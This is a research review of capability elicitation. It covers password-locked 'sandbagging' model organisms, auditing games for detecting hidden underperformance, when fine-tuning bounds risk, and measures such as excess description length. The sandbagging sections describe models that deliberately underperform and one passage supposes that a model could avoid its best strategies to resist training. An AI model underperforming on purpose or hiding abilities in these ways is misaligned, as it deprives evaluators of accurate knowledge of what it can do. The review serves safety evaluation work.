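Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, the password. They began with a capable model, usually with 7 billion weights, and a much weaker one, often with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned the capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate the weak model when the password was missing or wrong. The usual password was "This problem is quite special,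 read it carefully!", and the wrong ones included "Swordfish are the best fish."

The password doesn't help solve a problem, so if the locked model succeeds with it, the weights must already hold the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They exclude prompts that supply the capability, such as one containing a French-English dictionary when the test is translating single words. Anyone trying to unlock the model without the password then aims to match its score with the password.

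In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), researchers gave locked models the stored internal states for a password instead of its text. States from a wrong password restored the ability as fully as states from the right one, and states from part of the password partly restored it, so the lock does not work like an ordinary password check.

### How few demonstrations it takes

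On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by fine-tuning on a single good demonstration. They needed a few hundred demonstrations for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Krasheninnikov, a co-author, explains in the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (2024) that each multiple-choice answer gives the model only about one token of information.

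The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations it received. Training on a few answers no better than those the locked model was already producing also raised accuracy slightly on two of the four main tasks, probably because it disturbed the lock rather than teaching the model anything.

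Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the other branches, and in a model locked on both mathematics and coding, demonstrations of one restored performance in the other. This transfer usually occurred even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with and the results on MMLU varied by subject.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt problems without the password, then trained it on the attempts that succeeded. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors in code. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-weight model, which almost never solved the problems and so left too few successes to reinforce. It failed when the locked model produced random tokens. The hidden ability was equally present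 in all these cases, so the failures came from the method.

All these models were locked after they had acquired their abilities, which might make the locks unusually shallow. So Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch to apply simple functions to strings of numbers, with the lock in place from the start. Demonstrations still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many.

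### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, added a stronger design called circuit-breaking, which supplements the password lock with further training that diverts the model's internal states whenever the password is missing. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions in those experiments, but activation steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

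Le and colleagues then showed that a different kind of steering does work on multiple-choice questions. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the model's internal states. They instead measured the states' position along one direction when the model answers honestly, and set the position to that value. In one small model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply.

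Across eleven password-locked models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked scores. It writes the same values for every question, so it can't be supplying the answers. It needs examples of the model answering honestly, which Le and colleagues could get by using the password. The method also failed on circuit-broken models, which diverted the corrected states again in later layers.

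Fine-tuning has its own failures. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on two password-locked models and two circuit-broken ones from *The Elicitation Game*. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs for the methods that involve training:

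| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training a few selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning on both password-locked models, while fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken ones. The last row shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. It sorts the attention heads into groups whose activity tends to vary together, and adjusts only the heads whose ties to their group weaken most when a model underperforms. The method used the same number of demonstrations as the other two kinds of training, so its lead on the password-locked models shows that ordinary fine-tuning had left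 much of the ability hidden. Part of the reason may be that the sets of multiple-choice demonstrations were small, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed many for MMLU.

Researchers are still making hidden capabilities harder to elicit. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that hide an ability to find software vulnerabilities, including some trained directly against the methods evaluators would use to elicit it.

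### The auditing games

In all these experiments, the people trying to elicit the hidden capability knew it existed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a test without that knowledge. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to judge whether each model was underperforming. After reading the models' answers, trying many prompts and examining internal states, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Once it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

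Training on one correct demonstration of a test fully restored both underperforming models' performance on that test, although the second team ran out of time to try this on one of them. On a set of hacking puzzles, a single demonstration raised one model's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by 13. Undoing the lock can explain only 13 of the 35 points. The rest might have come from an ability that even the password did not bring out, or from something the model learned from the demonstration. A model's score with the password is therefore only a minimum estimate of its ability.

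Tic-tac-toe is a clearer case of training conferring success. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could succeed every time by replaying the one game it had seen. A single demonstration usually raised scores to nearly 100%, even for models with no hidden capability. But one of the underperforming models also gained 41 points at tic-tac-toe after training on a single answer to a science question. That answer contained no moves to copy, so the gain must have come from an ability the model already had.

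Training a model on one task and testing it on another can miss a hidden capability. The model that underperformed only on hacking puzzles did not improve on them after training on other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, found that unlocking a capability on one task can unlock it on others, which makes this method look like a good way to reveal capabilities without teaching the model the tested task.

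### Wrappers

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied why one demonstration should be enough, using models small enough to inspect. They wrote abilities directly into the weights of some models as programs, and trained others on artificial text.

In one experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model that had learned to count the letter *a* in a string but had rarely been trained to count *b*, and fine-tuned it to count *b*. Every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *b*s or by counting *a*s and adding one. It learned to count *a*s and add one, so it did well on strings that fitted the pattern but badly on others. For a string with three *a*s and seven *b*s, for example, this method gives 4 instead of 7.

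Fine-tuning with a low learning rate, which makes small adjustments at each training step, left the model's old ability to count *a*s almost intact. When Jain and colleagues deleted just 5 to 15 neurons (the network's processing units), the model could count *a*s well again and lost its new skill. They call the small part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper". Higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation too.

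Their definitions make this more precise. A model has a capability if, for every input in a stated range, a simple linear formula can read the right result from the internal states at some layer. The model's final output may be different. Let *f*(*x*) be what an existing capability computes from an input *x*, and let *g* be a further step that fine-tuning on a small dataset can add. The capability is relevant to a new task if

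*g*(*f*(*x*))

gives the right answer on all the fine-tuning data. It is strongly relevant if this also holds across the whole task, and weakly relevant otherwise. In the example, *f* counts *a*s and *g* adds one, so counting *a*s is only weakly relevant to counting *b*s. A weakly relevant capability can produce a high score on a badly designed test even though fine-tuning has neither revealed nor conferred the ability that the evaluator meant to measure.

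Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count *a*s again. The old performance returned within 100 to 1,000 training steps when the original capability was strongly relevant to the fine-tuning task, and after about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. A comparison model that had learned to count *b*s in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*s, and did so only with the higher learning rate.

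### What a quick recovery shows

These experiments show that hidden abilities often return quickly, but an ability that appears quickly wasn't necessarily hidden. Suppose a model fails 100 different tests. It has the ability needed for 20 of them and lacks it for the other 80. Fine-tuning brings out the ability in 95% of the 20 cases and teaches it from scratch in 30% of the 80. Scores rise on 19 + 24 = 43 tests, but the model already had the ability for only 19 of those, or 44%. If fine-tuning taught the missing ability in only 2% of the 80 cases, the figure would be about 92%.

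Password-locked models help to estimate the 95%. To estimate the other number, researchers need to run the same fine-tuning on a matched model that never had the ability. Jain and colleagues did this with small models that write children's stories. They trained some models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The control had no twists in its pretraining data. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist for the control and for the two models that started at the same level:

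| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had learned twists, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Had learned twists, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

After 3,000 steps, the control wrote as many twists as the others, so the final score doesn't show which models had the ability to begin with. The evidence for that is in the earlier columns, and even there the control learned fairly fast. The figures are also rough. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories.

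A similar control would work for Greenblatt and colleagues' tiny models. Researchers could train one model on the real functions and then lock it, and train another only on the weak answers, in which half of the functions do nothing. Both models would then fail in the same way, and researchers would give them the same demonstrations. If the locked model recovered after 10 demonstrations and the control needed 1,000, recovery after 10 would be strong evidence of a hidden ability on that task, but it would be almost no evidence if both needed about 10.

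The control must match the model being tested in size and in everything it learned apart from the hidden capability. The experiment with GPT-2 and arbitrary word tags showed why: pretraining can make a network easier to teach even when it contains none of the answers. The weak model that a locked model imitates is therefore only a rough substitute for a proper control. For a large commercial model, a proper control would mean repeating most of pretraining without the relevant material, which is usually too expensive.

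### When fine-tuning gives an upper bound

Evaluators may care more about whether a model could do something dangerous than about whether an ability was hidden. For them, it can be very informative if a model still fails a test after fine-tuning. In the example with 100 tests, scores stay low on 57, and the model has the ability tested by only one of those. If fine-tuning sometimes teaches new abilities, the result may overstate what the original model could do, but it can still serve as an upper bound.

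Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what such a bound requires. The model must hold back on the training tasks if it would hold back on the test. Holding back must cost it something in training, and the training must then remove the behavior. All three conditions can fail:

- The model may hold back only on the test. Redwood Research imagines splitting ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing, with a model that underperforms on just one of the five test tasks. The model that underperformed only on hacking puzzles in the auditing games is a real example.
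- The demonstrations may be worse than what the model can do. A model that imitates them perfectly will then still underperform, as happened with Llama 7B's answers. People may face this problem when they try to demonstrate tasks to models that are better at them.
- Training may not find the better behavior. This happened when the locked models' attempts at mathematics almost never succeeded, and a capable model might deliberately avoid trying its best strategies so that training can't reinforce them.

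Making the training tasks more like the test helps with the first problem, but it increases the risk of teaching the model the capability being tested. Redwood Research notes that even GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. If evaluators trained a model to do this, they would learn little about the original model from its success.

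Prompt format can also undermine the bound. Chapman's *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* tested GPT-3.5 on chess, which the model could already play reasonably well when it received the game so far as a single block of standard notation. Chapman also tried presenting the moves as alternating chat messages, and fine-tuned the model on good moves in each format. Fine-tuning largely removed the performance differences between various instructions used with the single block, but the model remained clearly worse with alternating messages. An evaluator who had tried only alternating messages would have underestimated the model's chess ability.

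Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, replied that the title overstated the result. More training data might have closed the gap, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have used a very small adapter. The result would then apply only to one method and one model, but evaluators often have no better method available. They can at least try several formats and training set-ups and use the highest score, though someone else may still get a higher one.

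Experiments on locked models can't fully show how far to trust these bounds. Researchers built every one of these models to underperform, and abilities that go unused for other reasons may be harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they trained their models specifically to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to elicit. Redwood Research points out that such experiments can only check whether a method recovers a level of performance that researchers have already seen.

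## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

When a little fine-tuning makes a model succeed at a task, people may infer that the model already had the ability, because so little training could not have taught it. Testing this inference requires measuring the amount of fine-tuning, which researchers have done by counting training examples, trained parameters or bits of information.

### A thousand examples

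In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the number of training examples as their measure. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. In a controlled study, people judged its answers to be as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. To explain such results, *LIMA* proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

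If the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough. But we can infer the hypothesis from a small set's success only if we also assume that 1,000 examples could not have taught the ability. That assumption is safe for a chatbot's general knowledge, since 1,000 conversations cover very few of the subjects people ask about, but not for a task as small as the mushroom example.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares Llama-3 8B fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of either math word problems or questions that require several steps of reasoning. The examples written for each task worked far better on that task, which shows that the choice of examples matters as well as their number. They may have taught some of the skill, or a format that LIMA's conversations lacked, such as how to lay out a calculation.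 Counting examples doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and it gives a one-letter answer the same weight as a page of worked mathematics.

### A few trained parameters

Another approach is to limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. The results are expressed as a share of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one:

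share recovered = (score − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score).

If full fine-tuning raises a score from 20% to 80%, a model that reaches 50% has recovered half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters increased, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. This pattern held across several task types and model families, including reasoning models. These parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might achieve the same recovery with fewer.

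Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with an adapter they call TinyLoRA. An ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers at its smallest setting. TinyLoRA instead fixes a few patterns of change in advance and trains only how strongly to apply each one. If *W* is a table of weights, the new table is

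*W* + *v*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v*<sub>*u*</sub>*M*<sub>*u*</sub>,

where the *M*s are fixed random mixtures of the strongest directions in *W*, and training sets only the *v*s. Every layer can share the same *v*s, so a handful of numbers can adjust the whole network.

Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers are 208 bits, or 26 bytes, just enough to store the alphabet as plain text. Apart from a few bits from choosing the best of seven learning rates, everything the model learned in training had to fit in those 26 bytes. A method for understanding and solving word problems from scratch could not have fit, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that it had the knowledge and only its style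 had to change, perhaps toward longer solutions.

It is less certain how much training the 13 numbers improved the model. In a second set of results, which covers training on harder problems, Morris and colleagues list the same model's GSM8K score before training as 88.2%, a figure they took from earlier work. From that starting score, training 13 parameters added under 4 points instead of 15. Differences in the prompt and the grading probably explain much of the gap between the two starting scores. The improvement on harder tests is more persuasive. AMC23 consists of problems from an American high-school competition, and the last column averages six tests.

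| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the gap and 196 recovered 87%.

Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the small update may partly have brought out memorized solutions, as when Kevin recognizes vases he has seen before. All the tests were mathematical, so the result may not extend to other subjects.

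The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, 13 parameters brought the model to only 83% on GSM8K, and 120 brought it to 84%. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce everything in a written solution, including incidental wording, whereas a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, all of it about whether the attempt succeeded. Since the model started with the same abilities in both cases, the parameter count partly reflects how inefficient the training method is.

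### The shortest program

Examples, parameters and prompts can all be measured in bits. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to a model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, and its length includes all of these in compressed form but excludes standard software libraries.

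Without adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of similar length raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 out of 100.

The researchers also compared Olmo3-7B at different stages of its development. With random weights, no program they tried scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%, but it took a program of about 5 million bits. After the developers' later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and later training makes it much easier to reach. They note, however, that the later training included GSM8K's practice problems, which could explain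 part of the effect.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so each of these lengths is only an upper bound. Five million bits may be far more than the pretrained model needed.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model takes in during a particular round of fine-tuning. They start from the fact that a prediction can be turned into a code. If a model gives the correct label a probability *p*, an efficient code based on its predictions needs −log₂ *p* bits to send that label. A label with probability 1/2 needs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 needs 4 bits. This number of bits is also the model's loss, the quantity that fine-tuning is meant to reduce.

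If Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one, she could send him its billions of weights. But if Bob already has the original model, the training procedure and the questions, it takes fewer bits to send him the answers and let him repeat the training. Alice encodes the first answer using the original model's predictions. Bob decodes it with his copy, and both of them train on it, so their models remain identical. She encodes the second answer using the updated model, and so on. As the model gets better at predicting the answers, they take fewer bits to send. Once Bob has them all, he can make any further passes through the data without another message.

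Part of what Alice sends is detail that even the finished model could not have predicted. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model would need to encode the same number of new answers. The result is the excess description length:

EDL = (*ℓ*<sub>1</sub> + *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ℓ*<sub>*n*</sub>) − *nL*.

Here *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's loss on label *i* just before it trains on that label, *n* is the number of labels, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on test questions.

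Suppose that two models each start at 4 bits per label and end with a test loss of 1 bit. The first trains on four labels that cost 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits. Its excess description length is

8 − 4 × 1 = 4 bits.

The second trains on 100 labels whose cost falls evenly from 4 bits to 1. The average cost is 2.5 bits, so the total is 250 and the excess description length is

250 − 100 × 1 = 150 bits.

Both models improved by 3 bits per label and could have identical final test results, but the second took in almost forty times as much information as the first. Donoway and colleagues' account suggests that fine-tuning elicited a capability the first model already had and taught the second model a new one.

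The two models' totals also change differently with more data. If the first model trained on another 96 labels at 1 bit each, its total would still be 4 bits. If the second had stopped after four labels, its test loss would have been about 3.9 bits and its total would have been only about 0.3 bits.

| | Total after 4 labels | Per label | Total after 100 labels | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 4 bits | 1 | 4 bits | 0.04 |
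| Slow learner | 0.3 bits | 0.08 | 150 bits | 1.5 |

After four labels, the slow learner has the lower total because it has barely learned anything. A low value therefore suggests elicitation only when the model has improved a lot. The per-label figures fall for the fast learner and rise for the slow one, and Donoway and colleagues treat this difference as the main sign of whether fine-tuning reveals or confers a capability.

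### Random labels, rules, concepts and formats

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to explain what the measure responds to. In the simplest, the labels are random. If there are 16 equally likely labels, each costs 4 bits, however many the model has already seen. A model could memorize 100 of them, but its test loss would still be 4 bits, so the measure is 400 − 400 = 0. Memorizing answers that don't help with new questions adds nothing. (The random word tags in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are different. Each word kept its tag from training to test, so there was something useful to learn, and the measure would count it.)

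Another toy model shows how a single example can be enough. Suppose a model is equally inclined to follow any of 16 rules, each of which gives a different answer to a certain question. The correct answer takes 4 bits to encode and rules out 15 of the rules. If the rules usually give different answers to other questions too, every later answer will then take about 4 fewer bits to encode. Donoway and colleagues picture elicitation this way, with the example selecting a rule that the model could already follow.

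A yes-or-no answer can also carry more than one bit. If one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no", then "yes" has a probability of 1/8 and carries 3 bits. The one-bit maximum that Donoway and colleagues give for a two-way label applies only to the average, since "no" carries much less information and is much more likely.

Teaching often involves many separate concepts, and here the toy model resembles collecting a set of coupons. Each example covers one of *K* concepts, chosen at random, and seeing a concept once reduces the loss on its questions by Δ bits. After *n* examples, the expected value is approximately

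EDL = *K*Δ[1 − (1 + *u*)e<sup>−*u*</sup>], with *u* = *n*/*K*.

With 100 concepts worth 3 bits each, this gives:

| Examples | Total bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.26 |
| 180 | 161 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |

After 20 examples, the model has learned roughly 18 of the concepts and still does badly on most test questions. The value per example peaks at around 180 examples, when the model has learned more than 80 concepts. After that, most examples repeat concepts it has already learned. An evaluator who compared only the results at 180 and 1,000 examples would see the value per example falling and might mistake teaching for elicitation.

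Format learning can cause the same mistake with small amounts of data. Imagine that the original mushroom model gives the five answer letters a combined probability of only 1%, split evenly, because it puts most of its probability on essay-style answers. Encoding each correct letter then takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A model that always answered with a letter, but gave all five equal probability, would need log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The remaining 6.6 bits come from the unfamiliar format, and training on a few examples can remove most of them. The value per example may therefore fall at first and rise only later, when the model starts to learn about mushrooms. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or adjusting the probabilities, which here would mean rescaling those of the five letters to add up to 1.

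### Results from real models

Donoway and colleagues also summarize experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. In arithmetic and reasoning tasks, the information per token fell steadily with more data when they classed the task as elicitation, but rose at first when they classed it as teaching. When they shuffled the labels, the measure dropped to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports these experiments and extends the work to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance.

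In the most useful of these experiments, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured how much information a related task required. The earlier training reduced this amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from the one associated with teaching to the one associated with elicitation. As with password-locked models, the researchers knew what the model had already learned, so they could check the measure against it.

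Still, a low excess description length doesn't prove that the model already had the whole ability. Pretraining made it easier to teach GPT-2 even arbitrary word tags, and making a task easier to learn in this way would presumably lower the excess description length too. The measure shows how much information the fine-tuning data had to supply, but it can't distinguish a model that already had the rest of the ability from one that could learn it easily.

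### Why the number needs interpretation

The value depends heavily on how the researcher trains the model. Suppose one training run on 100 labels uses a high learning rate, so that the first label takes 4 bits to encode, the second takes 2, and each of the rest takes 1. The total is 104 bits. If the final test loss is 1 bit per label, the measure is 104 − 100 = 4 bits. Another run uses such a low rate that the model hardly changes during its first pass through the data, and every label takes about 4 bits. Later passes bring its test loss down to 1 bit as well, but its measure is about 400 − 100 = 300 bits, even if the two runs end with the same model.

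Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence meaningful because some training procedures extract information more efficiently. They advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks. A fixed procedure makes comparisons fairer, but a learning rate that suits one model may be poor for another. Evaluators could instead try many settings and report the lowest value, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do when they look for the shortest program.

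A value near zero can mean at least two things. The model may have nothing left to learn because it already predicts the answers well, for example at 1 bit each before and after training. Or the labels may be random, so that they contain no pattern to learn. The loss distinguishes the two cases, since it is low in the first and high in the second.

Rare abilities also produce small values. A rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of questions reduces the average loss by only 0.03 bits, so an evaluator looking for a dangerous ability in a narrow subject should measure it on questions about that subject. The measure doesn't distinguish a sound method from a shortcut that works equally well on the test questions. Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning experiments such as the 13-parameter one.

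The measure also doesn't provide a threshold between elicitation and teaching. Some limit is needed, since unrestricted training could give an untrained network almost any ability, but Donoway and colleagues don't say how many bits it should be. They report that small adapters begin to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation and above 1 bit per parameter in teaching. These figures describe when an adapter reaches its capacity. They are observations with no theory to explain them, and they leave the range from 0.1 to 1 unassigned. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise see no principled way to choose a program length that would count as superficial.

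A sensible threshold would have to depend on the task, as would a limit on the number of examples. In the mushroom example, 100 answers at 2.3 bits each come to about 230 bits. Choosing one telltale feature for each of five families from a list of 1,000 takes about 50 bits, so the training answers could have supplied the whole rule. Matching 10,000 Finnish words to their meanings would take more than 100,000 bits. A model that translated Finnish well after fine-tuning that supplied 2,000 bits must have known most of those words already.

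The best comparison is between the information a model took in during fine-tuning and the information it would have needed if it had lacked the ability beforehand. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a similar quantity, the difference in length between the shortest program that does a task without the model and the shortest that does it with the model. They did not calculate it, because the length without the model is so hard to estimate. An evaluator who can train a matched control model that never had the ability could use it to get a rough substitute.

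### Counting any gain as acquisition

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use a simpler definition of acquisition that leaves out the amount of information. They studied models that match images with text, and they define what a model has acquired as its best score during fine-tuning minus its score beforehand. In the mushroom example, this difference would be 60 points whether the training had taught the answer format, undone a refusal or taught the model about mushrooms.

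The definition suits Onda and colleagues' purpose of finding out whether an ability appeared during training and later declined. One of their tests required models to match photographs with descriptions that listed visible features, such as a bird's coloring, without naming the species. In one run, a model trained only on the names of birds briefly improved at this, from about 13.9% to at least 15.6%, even for birds outside its training set. The training text contained no descriptions except the names, some of which mention a visible feature, such as "red-winged blackbird". The names may have taught the model something about such features, or training on them may have made it easier for the model to use a connection between descriptions and images learned in pretraining. In either case, the model acquired the ability during fine-tuning under their definition.

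## Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Facts about particular people and places are a cleaner test of what fine-tuning adds than skills such as addition, which a few hundred examples may teach in full. A model can't work out a little-known musician's birthplace from general skill. To answer correctly without a lucky guess, it must have stored the birthplace in pretraining or get it from another source. Learning one musician's birthplace also doesn't help it with another's. So if researchers fine-tune a model on one set of birthplaces and its accuracy rises on a separate set, the improvement must come from facts the model had already stored, apart from any better guessing.

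### Four levels of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, applied this idea to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023. Their questions came from a public dataset of simple facts, such as who founded an organization or where a person was born. They put each question to the model with 10 different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable token, and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. That made 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the questions into four levels:

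| Level | 10 most-probable answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The boundary between the last two levels depends on the number of samples. If the model has a probability *p* of giving the right answer each time, and the samples are independent, the chance that all 160 miss is

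(1 − *p*)<sup>160</sup>.

A fact that the model produces with probability *p* = 1% per try has about a 20% chance of being counted as unknown, and for *p* = 0.1% the chance is about 85%. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Only 5% of questions about which country something is in were classed as unknown, compared with 53% of those about birthplaces. The model probably did know more about countries, but 160 guesses will also hit the right country fairly often.

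The number of prompts used to label questions as unknown also matters. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than 10, the fine-tuned model later answered more of those questions correctly, so some of the labels must have been wrong. With all 10 prompts, no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

### Which facts the model learned first

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs, varying the share of unknown facts in each set. They trained for up to 50 passes through the data and tested the model on facts that were not in the training set.

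The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By the 50th pass it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had fallen. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where *k* is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 4 percentage points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8%.

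Removing the unknown examples hardly changed the peak accuracy, but it prevented most of the later decline. The unknown examples were therefore harmless until the model learned them. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that were missing from the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one level at a time. These are the percentages of all test questions that the model answered correctly:

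| Training examples | At the peak | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |

Training on maybe-known examples helped most. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on maybe-known test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and left accuracy on highly known ones almost unchanged. Both training sets taught the same answer format, so format can't explain the difference. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence against the strongest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the choice of examples affected how well the model used facts it already had. This counts as revealing a capability, though gradually, because the model could already produce these facts with some prompts and fine-tuning made it do so more reliably.

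### What a model answers when it doesn't know

A model that can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar questions can still learn what sort of answer such questions usually get. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. When tested on new questions, the model tended to predict the correct letter for familiar questions. The less familiar the question, the closer its predictions came to an even split between B and C.

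On trivia questions, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model said "I don't know" more often the less familiar a new question was. In a control run, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random training questions, and the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on familiarity. Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabeling on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. After 50 passes through the training data, the model answered only 55.6% of test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right. Accuracy also no longer fell with longer training.

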